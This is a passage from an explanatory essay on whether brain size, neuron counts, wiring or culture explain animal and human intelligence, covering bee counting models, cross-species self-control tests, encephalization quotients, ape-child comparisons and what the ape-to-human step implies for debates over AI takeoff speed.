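2. The second receives a strong signal from the first and holds it briefly, so its activity is near its maximum after any recent change.
3. The third receives a weak signal from the first and also holds it, so its activity builds up as the bee passes over more shapes.
4. The fourth subtracts the third's activity from the second's. The more shapes the bee has passed, the lower the result.

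The simulated bee chooses two shapes over four by leaving a display if the fourth neuron's activity drops below about 0.8, and landing if it finishes looking before that happens. Reversing the rule makes it choose the larger number. The bee never compares two displays or represents a number as such.

Given the view along a real bee's recorded flight path, the model landed on and rejected the same displays as the bee. It also reproduced the main results of the honeybee experiment, including the preference for an empty display, and did better than the honeybees, which had failed to choose zero over two. Howard's team hadn't recorded flight paths, so for this comparison Vasas and Chittka assumed that the bees passed over each shape exactly once. *Bumblebees Use Sequential Scanning of Countable Items in Visual Patterns* (MaBouDi, Galpayage Dona and colleagues, 2020) later found that bumblebees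 do inspect shapes one by one and rarely revisit any.

The whole task takes more than four neurons, because the bee also has to steer from shape to shape and remember which ones it has visited, and the model does neither. *Numerical Cognition Based on Precise Counting with a Single Spiking Neuron* points out that Vasas and Chittka also set the strengths of the connections by hand, so the model doesn't explain how a bee could learn them. They expect real bees to use more neurons, perhaps tens for the memory alone, but that would still be a tiny part of the million in a bee's brain.

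The way the bee moves also saves computation, because looking at one shape at a time makes a hard visual problem easy. An earlier model that estimates the number of items in an image, up to five, uses 480 units, plus 50 for input. The bee's better method replaces most of the processing power the task would otherwise need, as McCarthy believed better methods could in computers.

Researchers could test whether bees use this method. If they do, a bee interrupted halfway through a display should underestimate the number of shapes, because the memory fades. A bee should also be unable to learn to choose the middle of three numbers. Bees may not use number at all. *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks* (MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues, 2021) argues that bees can solve such tasks with other cues. For example, a display with more shapes also tends to have more edges.

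### Clever at one thing, or at many

The bee experiments show that behaviour which looks like understanding can need very little processing power. Vasas and Chittka's model does the counting task without any concept of number. If bees work in a similar way, their success at counting is not evidence that they understand numbers, or that a million neurons are enough for understanding.

The same doubt applies to crows, though less strongly. *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* notes that much of the evidence comes from testing different species on their own specialities, such as tool use by New Caledonian crows and food hiding by scrub jays. Each species might have evolved a separate skill for its way of life, in which case combining the results would make crows look more versatile than any single species is.

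To answer this, researchers have to give the same birds many unrelated problems, including ones that their ancestors never faced. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* partly does this by comparing ravens with apes on both kinds of skill. Good results across such tests are hard to explain by a separate shortcut for each, so the evidence for some general understanding is stronger in ravens than in bees. But these tests use apes as the standard, so even if a bird matched apes on every test, we still wouldn't know how little processing power is enough for what people can do.

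## One test given to 36 species: which measure of the brain predicts performance?

The tube test that crows and apes both pass comes from "The evolution of self-control", an unusually large comparison that Evan MacLean and many colleagues published in 2014. They tested 567 animals from 36 species, mostly primates but also dogs, wolves, small rodents, a few birds and Asian elephants. Because so many species faced the same problems, researchers could check which measure of the brain predicts the results, instead of choosing the measure that gives the most believable ranking.

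### Two tests of self-control

In the tube test, an animal has to reach round to an open end instead of grabbing at food it can see through the wall. The other task, called A-not-B, tests whether an animal can abandon a choice that has worked before. *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes both. A-not-B works like this:

1. The experimenter hides food in container A, at one end of a row of three, while the animal watches. The animal gets the food if it chooses A.
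2. They repeat this until the animal is used to finding food in A.
3. In the last trial, the experimenter moves the food in full view from A to container B, at the other end of the row.
4. The animal chooses again. Going back to A is an error.

A species' score on the A-not-B test is the percentage of its animals that chose correctly in the last trial. Its score on the tube test is the percentage of correct trials.

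The researchers then had to allow for shared ancestry. Chimpanzees and bonobos have similar brains and similar scores partly because they inherited both from a recent common ancestor, so they don't count as two independent pieces of evidence. The usual correction starts from an ordinary straight-line fit:

score = a + b × log(brain volume) + error

An ordinary fit assumes that the species' errors are independent. The corrected version allows two species' errors to be correlated in proportion to how much evolutionary history they share. A number λ, usually between 0 and 1, sets the strength of this correlation, and researchers estimate it from the data. Ancestry makes no difference if λ is 0, while a λ of 1 means that relatives resemble each other as much as they would if the trait had drifted at random along the branches of the family tree.

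With ancestry taken into account, absolute brain volume was the best predictor of the scores, ahead of brain size relative to the body. Among primates, species with more varied diets also did better, but species that live in larger groups did not. These results suggest that brain size matters, and they count against using body weight to explain why whales and elephants aren't smarter than humans despite having larger brains.

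### The elephants' failure

The elephants had by far the largest brains of the 36 species but did badly. MacLean told Live Science that they completed only the A-not-B task (*Animals with Bigger Brains Have More Self-Control*).

In Nautilus' *The Paradox of the Elephant Brain*, Herculano-Houzel, whose team had counted an elephant's neurons, considers several explanations for the elephants' poor performance. One is that they may not have cared about the food or the task. The one that interests her most is that they have too few neurons in the prefrontal part of the cortex. But elephants have more cortical neurons than macaques or baboons, so if that number determined the score, they should have done better than those monkeys. Her explanation could still be right if elephants have very few prefrontal neurons, but that is a different claim from one about the whole cortex.

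The task may not have suited elephants. To succeed, an animal has to watch a person's hand move the food and then act on what it saw. Elephants rely more on smell, hearing and touch than on sight, and Asian elephants have failed to follow human pointing in earlier experiments. Hope, Jacobson and colleagues therefore gave 16 elephants in Thailand a version of the tube test adapted to trunks, reported in *Asian elephants (Elephas maximus) demonstrate inhibitory control in a detour task* (2026).

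The researchers fixed a black box to a tree at each elephant's eye level, with fruit inside and an opening at either the top or the bottom. Once the elephant had learned to reach round to the opening, they swapped the box for a transparent one with five small holes in the front, so the elephant could see and smell the fruit straight ahead. The elephants got their trunks into the opening about as quickly as they had with the black box.

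That could mean they controlled an impulse to reach straight for the fruit. But Hope and colleagues admit that the elephants may have had no such impulse, because the sight and smell of the fruit weren't tempting enough. The next part of the experiment is more convincing. When the researchers turned the transparent box so that the opening was on a different side, the elephants took significantly longer, a sign that they had formed a habit and were still following it. They became faster again over the next few trials, though older elephants adjusted more slowly. Even with the box turned, the elephants got the fruit in less than a minute, according to Nautilus' *Elephants Think Before They Act* (2026).

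Hope and colleagues measured time, while MacLean's team counted errors, so nobody can yet compare elephants with chimpanzees on the same scale. But the elephants' failure in 2014 is no longer good evidence that an animal with a very large brain can have very poor self-control.

### Dividing by body weight

The encephalization quotient, or EQ, is the best-known way to put humans ahead of elephants and whales. Harry Jerison, who introduced it in its modern form, used this formula:

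EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3)), with both masses in grams

The exponent of 2/3 comes from geometry. An animal eight times as heavy as another of the same shape has only four times as much skin (8^(2/3) = 4). Jerison thought the brain tissue needed to run a body should grow with the body's surface area.

| Species | Body | Expected brain | Actual brain | EQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 65 kg | 194 g | 1,350 g | 7.0 |
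| Elephant | 5,000 kg | 3,509 g | 4,619 g | 1.3 |
| Sperm whale | 40,000 kg | 14,035 g | 8,000 g | 0.6 |

By this measure, a person's brain is seven times as large as expected for a mammal of the same weight, while a sperm whale's is little more than half the expected size. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* explains that EQ is based on the idea that brain tissue not needed to run the body is free for more demanding work.

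That explanation is reasonable, but the formula divides by the expected brain mass, and we would have to subtract it to find how much tissue is left over. The elephant would then have 1,110 grams left over and the human 1,156, which is nearly the same. The whale would have a negative amount, which can't be right for an animal that hunts, navigates and exchanges complicated patterns of clicks. So 0.12 × body mass^(2/3) is an average for mammals, and we can't read it as the amount of brain that a body needs.

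EQ also gives the wrong order for some animals that researchers have tested extensively. Gorillas are better problem solvers than capuchin monkeys, but a 120-kilogram gorilla with a 490-gram brain has an EQ of about 1.7, while a 3-kilogram capuchin with a 70-gram brain has an EQ of about 2.8.

EQ can change without any change in the brain. If a person goes from 65 to 100 kilograms by gaining fat, their EQ falls from 7.0 to 5.2. EQ particularly underrates whales, because much of their weight is blubber, which needs few nerves.

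The choice of exponent also matters a lot. Many biologists prefer ¾ to Jerison's ⅔. With ⅔, a human's EQ is 5.3 times an elephant's and 12 times a sperm whale's. With ¾, it is 7.6 times the elephant's and 21 times the whale's. No single exponent suits all mammals. *The bigger the animal, the bigger its brain?* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2024), by researchers who had reanalysed the data, reports that brain size rises much more steeply with body size in some groups than in others, and less steeply within a family than within the larger order it belongs to. It also reports that some of the biggest animals have smaller brains than the usual rule predicts. Dolan's *Humans are the exception* (2024) covers the same work. If brains generally fail to keep up with the largest bodies, a sperm whale's low EQ may be due more to the formula than to anything unusual about the whale.

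### Size, neurons or density?

In 2007, before MacLean's team, Robert Deaner and colleagues found that absolute brain size predicted primates' general ability better than EQ did. They measured general ability with a single score that combined the results of many earlier experiments, on tasks such as following a hidden object and reversing a learned choice.

*Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* confirms this but adds that body size seems to predict the primates' scores even better. Few people think a heavier body itself makes a primate smarter. Larger primates also have larger brains, live longer and may find the apparatus easier to handle, so almost anything that increases with size will correlate with the scores. The article also describes Deaner's data as neither accurate nor comprehensive.

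Relative brain size predicts performance better in some groups. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* reports that when researchers gave a puzzle box to many species of carnivores, those with larger brains for their body size were more likely to open it. Species with larger absolute brain sizes also tended to do better.

Herculano-Houzel proposed a replacement for both measures in 2017, the number of neurons in the cortex or, in birds, the pallium. Using scores from the tube test, she could explain the crows' success by their many pallial neurons. Across the primates and birds in her comparison, scores did rise with the number of neurons. The species at the top, however, are hard for any of these measures to put in order:

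| Species | Brain volume | EQ | Cortical or pallial neurons | Tube test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 368 cm³ | 2.4 | about 8 billion | 100% |
| Raven | 14.5 cm³ | 1.1 | about 1.2 billion | 100% |
| Orangutan | 377 cm³ | 2.2 | about 9 billion | 99% |
| Jackdaw | 5.2 cm³ | 1.2 | about 0.5 billion | 97% |
| Gorilla | 490 cm³ | 1.7 | about 9 billion | 94% |

(The EQs assume typical body weights of 45, 1.2, 55, 0.22 and 120 kilograms, and apply Jerison's formula for mammals to the birds as well.)

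Birds and apes differ less in neuron count than in brain size, but the difference is still large. Gorillas have about 18 times as many neurons in the relevant region as jackdaws, and ravens have a number comparable to monkeys, yet jackdaws and ravens scored about as well as the apes.

Better evidence for neuron counts comes from birds in the wild. A team counted the neurons of 111 species and compared the counts with a database of more than 4,400 published reports of birds eating a new food or getting food in a new way. Among the 99 species they could analyse, those with more neurons in the pallium were more innovative, after correcting for ancestry. The number of neurons in the cerebellum predicted innovation less well, and the number in the brainstem, which is less involved in cognition, predicted it least well. This difference between regions makes it less likely that the result is just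 an effect of having a big brain.

The same team proposed a way to settle the dispute between absolute and relative size. The pallium is a large part of a bird's brain, so if a species evolves many extra neurons there, its brain becomes larger both in absolute terms and relative to its body. An ostrich's brain is large mainly because its body is, so by this reasoning the ostrich needn't be especially clever. This approach uses body size better than EQ does, because the researchers treat a large relative brain size as a clue to extra neurons and then check by counting them.

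Neuron density is part of Dicke and Roth's measure of information-processing capacity. *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity* found that species with more densely packed neurons are better at telling quantities apart. But in the bird study, innovation went down as density went up, because birds with more neurons tend to have them less densely packed. Density may help with only some tasks, or it may just be a proxy for something else. No one has tested Dicke and Roth's full measure on this scale, because researchers have measured signalling speed and the distance between neurons in too few species.

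### Why the correlations may mislead

MacLean's tests may partly have measured how well animals can follow a person's hands. To test this, another group of researchers trained some New Caledonian crows to track food that a person was moving, and gave others unrelated training that also required them to hold back a response. The birds trained to track food were more likely to pass A-not-B afterwards. So at least some of the crows' earlier errors came from losing track of the food, and a shortage of neurons can't explain errors that the birds stopped making after practice at tracking.

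This could distort the whole comparison, because monkeys and apes have hands themselves and are good at watching what other hands do. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* reanalysed the A-not-B scores and found that only monkeys and apes, taken as a group, did better than chance. Among monkeys and apes, species with larger brains did better, but among other mammals brain size made no detectable difference (p = 0.71). It concludes that only monkeys and apes have this kind of self-control. The evidence for birds comes from three species and the evidence for rodents from one, and the crows' improvement after training is a good reason to doubt the conclusion.

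The score expected by chance also depends on how the animals choose. If they choose at random among the three containers, they should be right a third of the time. If they ignore the middle one, they should be right half the time, and in that case the non-primates were probably doing worse than chance because they kept returning to A. An animal that lost sight of the food would also return to A, since the food had always been there.

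The tube test probably underestimates parrots' self-control. Kabadayi and colleagues note that parrots score low on it but are among the best animals at the harder task of turning down a small reward now to get a larger one later. Their low scores are therefore probably due to some difficulty with tubes other than poor self-control. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports that a small songbird does better on the test than its brain size would predict.

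Researchers also disagree about whether detour tests measure self-control at all. Besides experience with transparent objects, Hope and colleagues list other influences on the results, including persistence, boldness and hunger. In some studies, animals' results on detour tests were unrelated to their results on A-not-B. In others, individuals and species that did better on one test also tended to do better on another.

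Small samples are another problem, since MacLean's team tested an average of about 16 animals per species. If 16 animals each take the final A-not-B trial once and eight get it right, the species scores 50%, but its true success rate could easily be anywhere from 25% to 75%. Many of the differences between species on this task are smaller than that range.

Correcting for ancestry reduces the risk of mistaking shared descent for an effect of brain size, but does not remove it. Suppose the common ancestor of monkeys and apes evolved a larger brain and, for unrelated reasons, became better at watching hands. Its descendants might then all have large brains and high scores, and each species would look like separate evidence that brain size matters, even though the two changes had happened together only once. The best protection is to look for the same relationship separately within several groups.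 On the A-not-B test, it appears within monkeys and apes but not among the other mammals. The 2017 comparison of neuron numbers did not correct for ancestry.

Finally, researchers have tested many predictors against the same few sets of scores. If someone tests ten irrelevant predictors, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant. MacLean's team compared brain volume, relative brain size, diet and group size, and others have since tested neuron counts against the same scores. Even when a correlation is real, it's hard to tell which predictor explains the scores, because brain volume, neuron number and body size all rise together.

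### How much is left to explain?

How much of the difference between species comes from their brains depends on which species and which test we consider. Across the five species in the table above, plus bonobos and New Caledonian crows, the logarithm of brain volume accounts for only about 2% of the variation in tube-test scores. This is partly because nearly all of them scored over 90%, which leaves little variation to explain. Brain size would account for much more of the variation in a comparison that ran from mice to chimpanzees.

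The reanalysis divided 26 species into seven groups by type of animal, and its statistics imply that a species' group accounts for 54% of the variation in A-not-B scores, or about 40% after allowing for the number of groups. These groups differ in brain size, but also in hands, eyesight, diet and experience of people. So the variation that correlates with brain size isn't all due to brain size.

The dispute over dinosaur intelligence led to some agreement about how well neuron counts predict ability. Herculano-Houzel's defenders call the number of neurons in the forebrain the best available guide to a species' abilities. Caspar and colleagues don't deny that neuron numbers matter, but point out that both sides consider the correlation too noisy to infer a particular species' behavior from it. The correlation is least reliable for comparing distantly related animals, such as an elephant and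 a person, or a whale and a crow.

In *The Relationship between Cognition and Brain Size or Neuron Number*, Barron and Mourmourakis (2024) observe that the correlations get weaker as researchers include a wider range of animals, though a general law of brain size ought to become clearer with more varied evidence. They would rather model how neurons connect, to work out when a larger network would help and when a different arrangement would. For example, adding neurons to the four-neuron model of counting in bees wouldn't make it any better at arithmetic.

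A comparison of apes, crows and pigeons on five kinds of ability suggests that the number of neurons was a poor guide to what the animals could eventually do, but may predict how fast they learn and how easily they apply a rule to a new situation. If so, scores from a single final trial would miss much of the benefit of extra neurons.

Breeding experiments avoid many of the problems with comparing species. Researchers bred guppies for larger or smaller brains until the two lines differed by more than 15% in brain mass relative to body size. The large-brained fish did better on several tests of learning. Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019) counted neurons in both lines and found that the larger brains had more of them, as they report in *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*. The two lines have the same kind of body, the same senses and nearly the same brain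 design, so these results are better evidence that more neurons help than any cross-species correlation is. But the experiment can't show how much more neurons would improve an animal's performance without a change in brain design.

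## From apes to humans: more neurons, different wiring or accumulated culture?

The guppies' brains differed in size by about 15%, whereas the human brain is about three times as large as a great ape's. Our ancestors separated from the chimpanzees' only about six million years ago. No other comparison comes as close to showing what a brain can do after growing several times larger. If size explains the difference in ability, then the comparison is good evidence that more processing power can produce understanding, at least in a brain with a suitable design.

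### Why a rat can't grow a human brain

Brains of different sizes within a group of related animals tend to follow a simple rule:

brain mass = constant × (number of neurons)^a

*The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) reports that brain mass scales with the number of neurons raised to the power of 1.55 in rodents and 1.06 in primates. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as heavy, while a primate brain with ten times as many is only about 11 times as heavy. The average neuron, including its branches and synapses, gets much larger from smaller to larger rodent brains but stays about the same size as primate brains get larger.

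A capybara, the largest living rodent, has 1.6 billion neurons in a 75-gram brain, while a capuchin monkey has 3.7 billion in 52 grams. To reach the human total of 86 billion, the capybara would need about 54 times as many neurons. Its brain would then weigh about 480 times as much (54^1.55), or 36 kilograms, close to Herculano-Houzel's own figure of 35.

This estimate extends the rule far beyond any real rodent, so the exact weight is unreliable. An exponent of 1.45 would give 24 kilograms and one of 1.65 would give 54. But even 24 kilograms is more than twice the weight of any known brain.

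The scaling rule for primate brains predicts 93 billion neurons for a brain of 1.5 kilograms, and the human brain has 86 billion, only 7% fewer. Herculano-Houzel concludes that we have an ordinary but very large primate brain. She suggests that humans look exceptional next to gorillas because gorillas have unusually big bodies, not because we have unusually big brains.

The match is worse in the cortex, where she thinks neurons matter most for understanding. The rule predicts 25 billion cortical neurons and we have about 16 billion, a third fewer. The cerebellum has more neurons than predicted, which makes up part of the difference. Great apes have an estimated 8 or 9 billion cortical neurons, so we have roughly twice as many, not three times.

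The counts also don't measure wiring, so the human brain could have the expected number of cells and still be organised in a new way.

There are three main explanations of why people can do so much more than apes:

- Size: the human brain has so many neurons that it crossed some threshold.
- Wiring: a few changes in how the brain develops or connects made it work differently.
- Culture: language and imitation let people build on what others have learned, so results improved far more than individual ability did.

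### Was there a threshold?

A gorilla's brain is about three times the size of a baboon's, and ours is about three times the size of a gorilla's. Only the second of these differences produced science and cities. To explain this, Herculano-Houzel argues that because neurons work in combination, the benefit of adding them may rise exponentially, perhaps with a threshold at some critical number.

This is possible, but the number of combinations is poor evidence for it. An elephant's cerebellum has an astronomical number of possible states too, and most of them may be useless for understanding. The argument also doesn't predict where the threshold should be.

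Comparing monkeys with apes partly tests whether brain size matters. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave 18 macaques and baboons tasks that other researchers had used with apes and children. To their surprise, the monkeys' results were largely comparable to the apes'. Either the tasks are too crude to detect what an ape's extra neurons do, or tripling the brain made little difference at that stage. A threshold theory would predict the second possibility, but we would also expect it if size weren't very important.

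Another case is *Homo floresiensis*, an extinct human relative about a metre tall that lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until roughly 50,000 years ago. Its brain was a little over 400 cubic centimetres, close to a chimpanzee's, yet archaeologists found stone tools with its remains. If the species made them, this kind of toolmaking doesn't require a brain much larger than an ape's. The species may have descended from a larger-brained ancestor and kept that ancestor's wiring as its brain shrank, which would support the wiring explanation. But making stone tools is only a small part of what people can do, and nobody knows whether the species had language.

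Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours, possibly slightly larger. They made fire and complex tools but left much less art than later humans did, and died out about 40,000 years ago. This could mean that their brains worked less well than ours despite their size, or that they had fewer people to learn from because they lived in small, scattered groups. As with sperm whales, we can't test how well Neanderthals could think, and their extinction is a poor measure of it.

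Among living people, brain size predicts IQ scores only weakly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cites a correlation of 0.3 between skull size and IQ in *David Deutsch*, his interview with the physicist. Studies that use brain scans usually find a correlation of 0.2 to 0.3, so brain volume accounts for about 4% to 9% of the variation in scores.

Herculano-Houzel cites a study that found no significant correlation within families, though larger studies since have found a weak one. She also warns that bigger brains may not have more neurons than smaller ones within the same species. They didn't in her team's preliminary data on rats of the same age.

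Even a reliable correlation among people would be weak evidence about apes, because human brains vary far less than the threefold difference between ape and human brains. If a threshold exists, nearly all healthy people are above it.

### What might have changed in the wiring

Anatomists have proposed several features that make the human brain special, but some have not held up. They once thought the prefrontal cortex was disproportionately large in people, until better measurements contradicted this. Some also pointed to Von Economo neurons, which are large, unusually shaped cells found in people and great apes. Other researchers then found these cells in whales and elephants.

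Herculano-Houzel lists other plausible differences in the relative size of areas within the cortex, the amount of prefrontal white matter, and parts of the cerebellum. A prefrontal region called area 10 may have relatively more neurons in people than in other primates. She expects such changes to work together with the larger number of neurons.

Genetics also makes it hard to separate size from wiring. People have several genes that apes lack. When researchers add one of them, ARHGAP11B, to the developing brains of mice or marmosets, the brains produce more of the cells that give rise to cortical neurons. Another, SRGAP2C, makes synapses in mice mature more slowly and become more numerous. The first gene mainly affects how many neurons a brain has, and the second how they connect. Neither experiment gave an animal anything like human understanding, and researchers don't know how much each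 gene contributed to ours.

Slow development may have mattered too. A child's brain keeps growing and changing for years while the child learns from other people. Between one and two million years ago, the brains of an earlier human species, *Homo erectus*, seem to have matured faster than ours, more like a chimpanzee's. The main benefit of slower development may have been more time to absorb culture.

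### Toddlers against apes

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) is the best-known evidence for the cultural explanation. The researchers gave 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, and 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia. The children could talk but hadn't started school.

The children should have done better than the apes on every kind of task if people are more intelligent in general, but mainly on social tasks if people are specialised for learning from others.

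| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks, average | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Following an object moved out of sight | 79% | 64% | 60% |
| Choosing the larger amount after an addition | 64% | 69% | 61% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks, average | 74% | 36% | 33% |
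| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Following someone's gaze | 45% | 22% | 17% |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

The averages fit the cultural explanation very well. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* notes that a later study found similar results with bonobos.

But about half of the children's lead on the social tasks comes from one task, in which an adult demonstrated a solution. The social average gives equal weight to three groups of tasks, and this task, with only three trials, is a group by itself. Without it, the children's lead over chimpanzees shrinks from 38 percentage points to about 20.

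The children also did better than both kinds of ape on three of the four tasks about physical causes. Herrmann and colleagues therefore admit that people may be better at understanding hidden causes in general, including the thoughts that cause someone else's behaviour. That would be a broader ability than learning from others.

A more serious problem is that the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were toddlers. Their equal scores on physical tasks don't show that adult humans and adult chimpanzees reason equally well about the physical world. The cultural explanation is that children later pull ahead because they learn so much from other people. But their brains also mature during those years, and this study can't separate the two effects.

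Leavens, Bard and Hopkins criticise this comparison and eight others in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (2017). Researchers tested the apes, but not the children, in cages, used different procedures for the two groups, and in all but one study chose apes and children whose ages didn't overlap. The children had also spent their lives among people who pointed at things and looked at what they were talking about, while most of the apes had much less of this experience.

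Two of the apes in an earlier experiment on pointing, an orangutan called Chantek and a chimpanzee called Erika, had grown up in human surroundings. Overall, the apes did worse than children aged two and a half to three. But when Leavens compared the children with only Chantek and Erika, the children and the two apes did about equally well. This suggests that upbringing explains part of the difference, although two animals are a very small sample.

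Small differences in procedure can matter too. In one study, about half of the children pointed at a toy less than two metres away without moving closer, while all of the apes first moved as close as they could to the food they wanted, which was six metres away. When Leavens and colleagues put food at distances more like those in the children's test, about half of 166 chimpanzees gestured without moving closer.

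Herrmann and colleagues anticipated some of these objections. The apes in their study were bolder with new people and objects than the children were, so shyness is unlikely to explain the apes' low social scores. They also note that dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks but worse on physical ones. They take this as a sign that living in human culture has shaped dogs' abilities, but it may also mean that animals that are used to people have an advantage in these tests.

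Later experiments have narrowed the difference further. When a person falsely believes an object is in a certain place, chimpanzees look there before the person reaches for it, according to *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* warns against treating results from traumatised or deprived apes as the upper limit of what apes can do. Young children are probably still much better than apes at learning from demonstrations, but the 2007 scores likely exaggerate how much of this difference is innate.

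### How culture turns a small difference into a large one

Suppose each generation has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly from the one before. On average, the skill will last about ten generations before someone gets it wrong, because 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. At 95% it will last 20 generations, and at 99% it will last 100. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay about how suddenly AI might improve, uses the step from 90% to 95% to show how a small improvement in copying can greatly increase how much knowledge accumulates.

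History fits this account. People with brains much like ours have existed for at least 200,000 years, but farming, writing and science appeared in roughly the last 12,000. Brain size can't explain changes that came so long after brains stopped growing. It also can't explain the difference between a hunter-gatherer and an engineer today, who have the same kind of brain.

This doesn't explain why people could accumulate culture when chimpanzees accumulate so little. An animal needs good memory, attention and impulse control to copy reliably, and a larger brain might improve all of these. So a moderate increase in individual ability could have made copying reliable enough for culture to accumulate, in which case brain size and culture are parts of the same explanation.

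Culture may also make individuals more intelligent over evolutionary time. Sumatran orangutans are more sociable than Bornean ones, so they have more chances to learn from one another in the wild. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) tested both species in zoos, where conditions were similar, and found that the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. This supports the idea that species with more opportunities for social learning evolve greater ability. But the Sumatrans were also more cautious and better at restraining their impulses, and the study compared only two species.

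An animal's body also affects how much it benefits from intelligence. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, the researcher Carl Shulman cites claims that IQ correlates with success at about 0.6 in science but only 0.2 in simple manual work. He suggests that the benefit is smaller still for animals that have no hands or that live on food such as grass or plankton. If so, evolution may have done little to make whales more intelligent, however large their brains.

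### Could an ape's brain run a human mind?

Deutsch holds an extreme version of the wiring explanation. He told Patel that someone could, in principle, give an ape a fully human intellect by making intricate changes to its individual neurons to copy the program from a human mind into its brain. He thinks this would be highly immoral because it would deliberately create a person with deficient hardware.

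Deutsch regards brains as general-purpose computers, limited only by their speed and memory. An ape has less memory than a person, but he doesn't think this matters, because we never use all of ours at once. For example, he wasn't using his knowledge of how to drive or play the piano while talking to Patel.

He also thinks that creativity needs little computation. He argues that a wolf chasing a rabbit through an unfamiliar forest relies on a more sophisticated program than a person telling a story about a wolf, though only the person is being creative. If he is right, an ape's brain already does harder computing than much of what makes people special requires.

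The memory argument is weaker than it sounds. Deutsch didn't need to know how to drive during the interview, but his brain had to store that knowledge if he was going to drive home afterwards. If storage is proportional to the number of neurons, an ape's brain might hold a third of what a person's can. But someone who knew a third as much would still be a person, so this is an objection only if language and ordinary reasoning need more than a third of our storage, and nobody knows how much they need.

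People also have to keep several ideas in mind at once to follow a complicated argument. In the study by Herrmann and colleagues, chimpanzees remembered where a reward was on 95% of trials and children on 91%. This test was too easy to show how much an ape can hold in mind, let alone how much it could with different wiring.

Surgery on children provides better evidence. Doctors sometimes remove or disconnect one half of a child's cortex to stop severe epilepsy. The remaining half would normally have about 8 billion neurons, roughly as many as a chimpanzee's entire cortex is estimated to have. Many of these children can still talk, and some later score in the normal range on intelligence tests, though many have lasting disabilities.

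These cases support Deutsch. They also count against any threshold between 8 and 16 billion cortical neurons, at least for language. But the children still have a human cerebellum, which has several times as many neurons as their remaining cortex, and that cortex has human wiring. The cases therefore show that a human brain can lose much of its cortex and still support a human mind, but not that a rewired ape brain could support one.

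### Why AI forecasters argue about chimpanzees

People who forecast AI disagree about takeoff speed, which is whether machines will become enormously powerful gradually or almost overnight. The step from apes to humans is one of their few examples of a large change in general intelligence.

If humans surpassed other apes mainly because their brains grew, a threefold increase in processing power was enough to produce an enormous jump in ability. Developers can increase an AI system's computing power by much more than that, and might get a similar jump. If a small change in wiring was responsible, one new idea about how to design AI might be enough. If the cause was mostly culture, the difference between apes and humans is much weaker evidence about how much processing power AI needs.

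In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued for a more gradual change. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He thinks chimpanzees are bad at technology because evolution wasn't selecting them for it. Simple changes might have made them much better at accumulating culture, but natural selection doesn't favor changes for benefits that come many generations later. AI developers try to make their systems useful, so Christiano expects them to find such improvements early and progress to be smoother.

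Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could become dangerous suddenly, disputed this in a 2021 discussion with Christiano. He says that chimpanzees have at least 95% of our "brain tech" but less than 10% of our effect on the world. Evolution selected our ancestors for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brains could also design nuclear plants. Since this took relatively few genes, he infers that small changes to a mind's design can bring very large gains.

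Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends more on wiring than on size. But size makes his conclusion more alarming, because a developer who found the right design could run it on a hundred times as many processors, while evolution could not expand a brain in the same way. He accepts that AI may become general at an earlier and weaker stage than our ancestors did, but denies that this would give the world years of moderately powerful AI before something much stronger arrived.

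Yudkowsky is right that human brains prove such a design is possible. But his figure of 95% is a rough guess, and the effect on the world that he compares it with is mostly the result of culture. A person who grew up alone in a forest would be as unable to build a nuclear plant as a chimpanzee is. The difference between what an individual person and an individual chimpanzee can do without help is much smaller, and so is the jump we have to attribute to a few genes.

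Christiano's argument also has a weakness, because developers can overlook simple improvements just as evolution did. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives the example of neural networks, which AI researchers largely dismissed for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them. If developers find an idea late, when much more computing power is available, it could have a larger effect than it would have had earlier. The essay gives a 50% chance that simple changes could have made animals much better at culture, and only a 30% chance that developers will keep finding all such improvements to AI.

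Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that human evolution is not evidence for a sudden jump in AI. The cultural explanation gives a good reason to doubt the comparison. Our ancestors went from almost no accumulated knowledge to a great deal, and they had to create it as they went along. From the start, developers have trained language models on a large part of what people have written, so the models can't repeat that jump. They could still become much better at using what they have read, and computers can copy a finished program without the errors that limit how much one generation of people passes on to the next.

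## The human brain measured in computer operations

Deutsch's claim that an ape's brain could run a human mind depends on how much computing a human mind needs. The argument from large brains does too, because it relies on machines already having enough processing power. Moravec got his figure of 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 operations per second, by scaling up from the retina. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith compared several methods and consulted more than 30 experts. He is a philosopher by training and was working for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to forecast when AI systems could do what people do.

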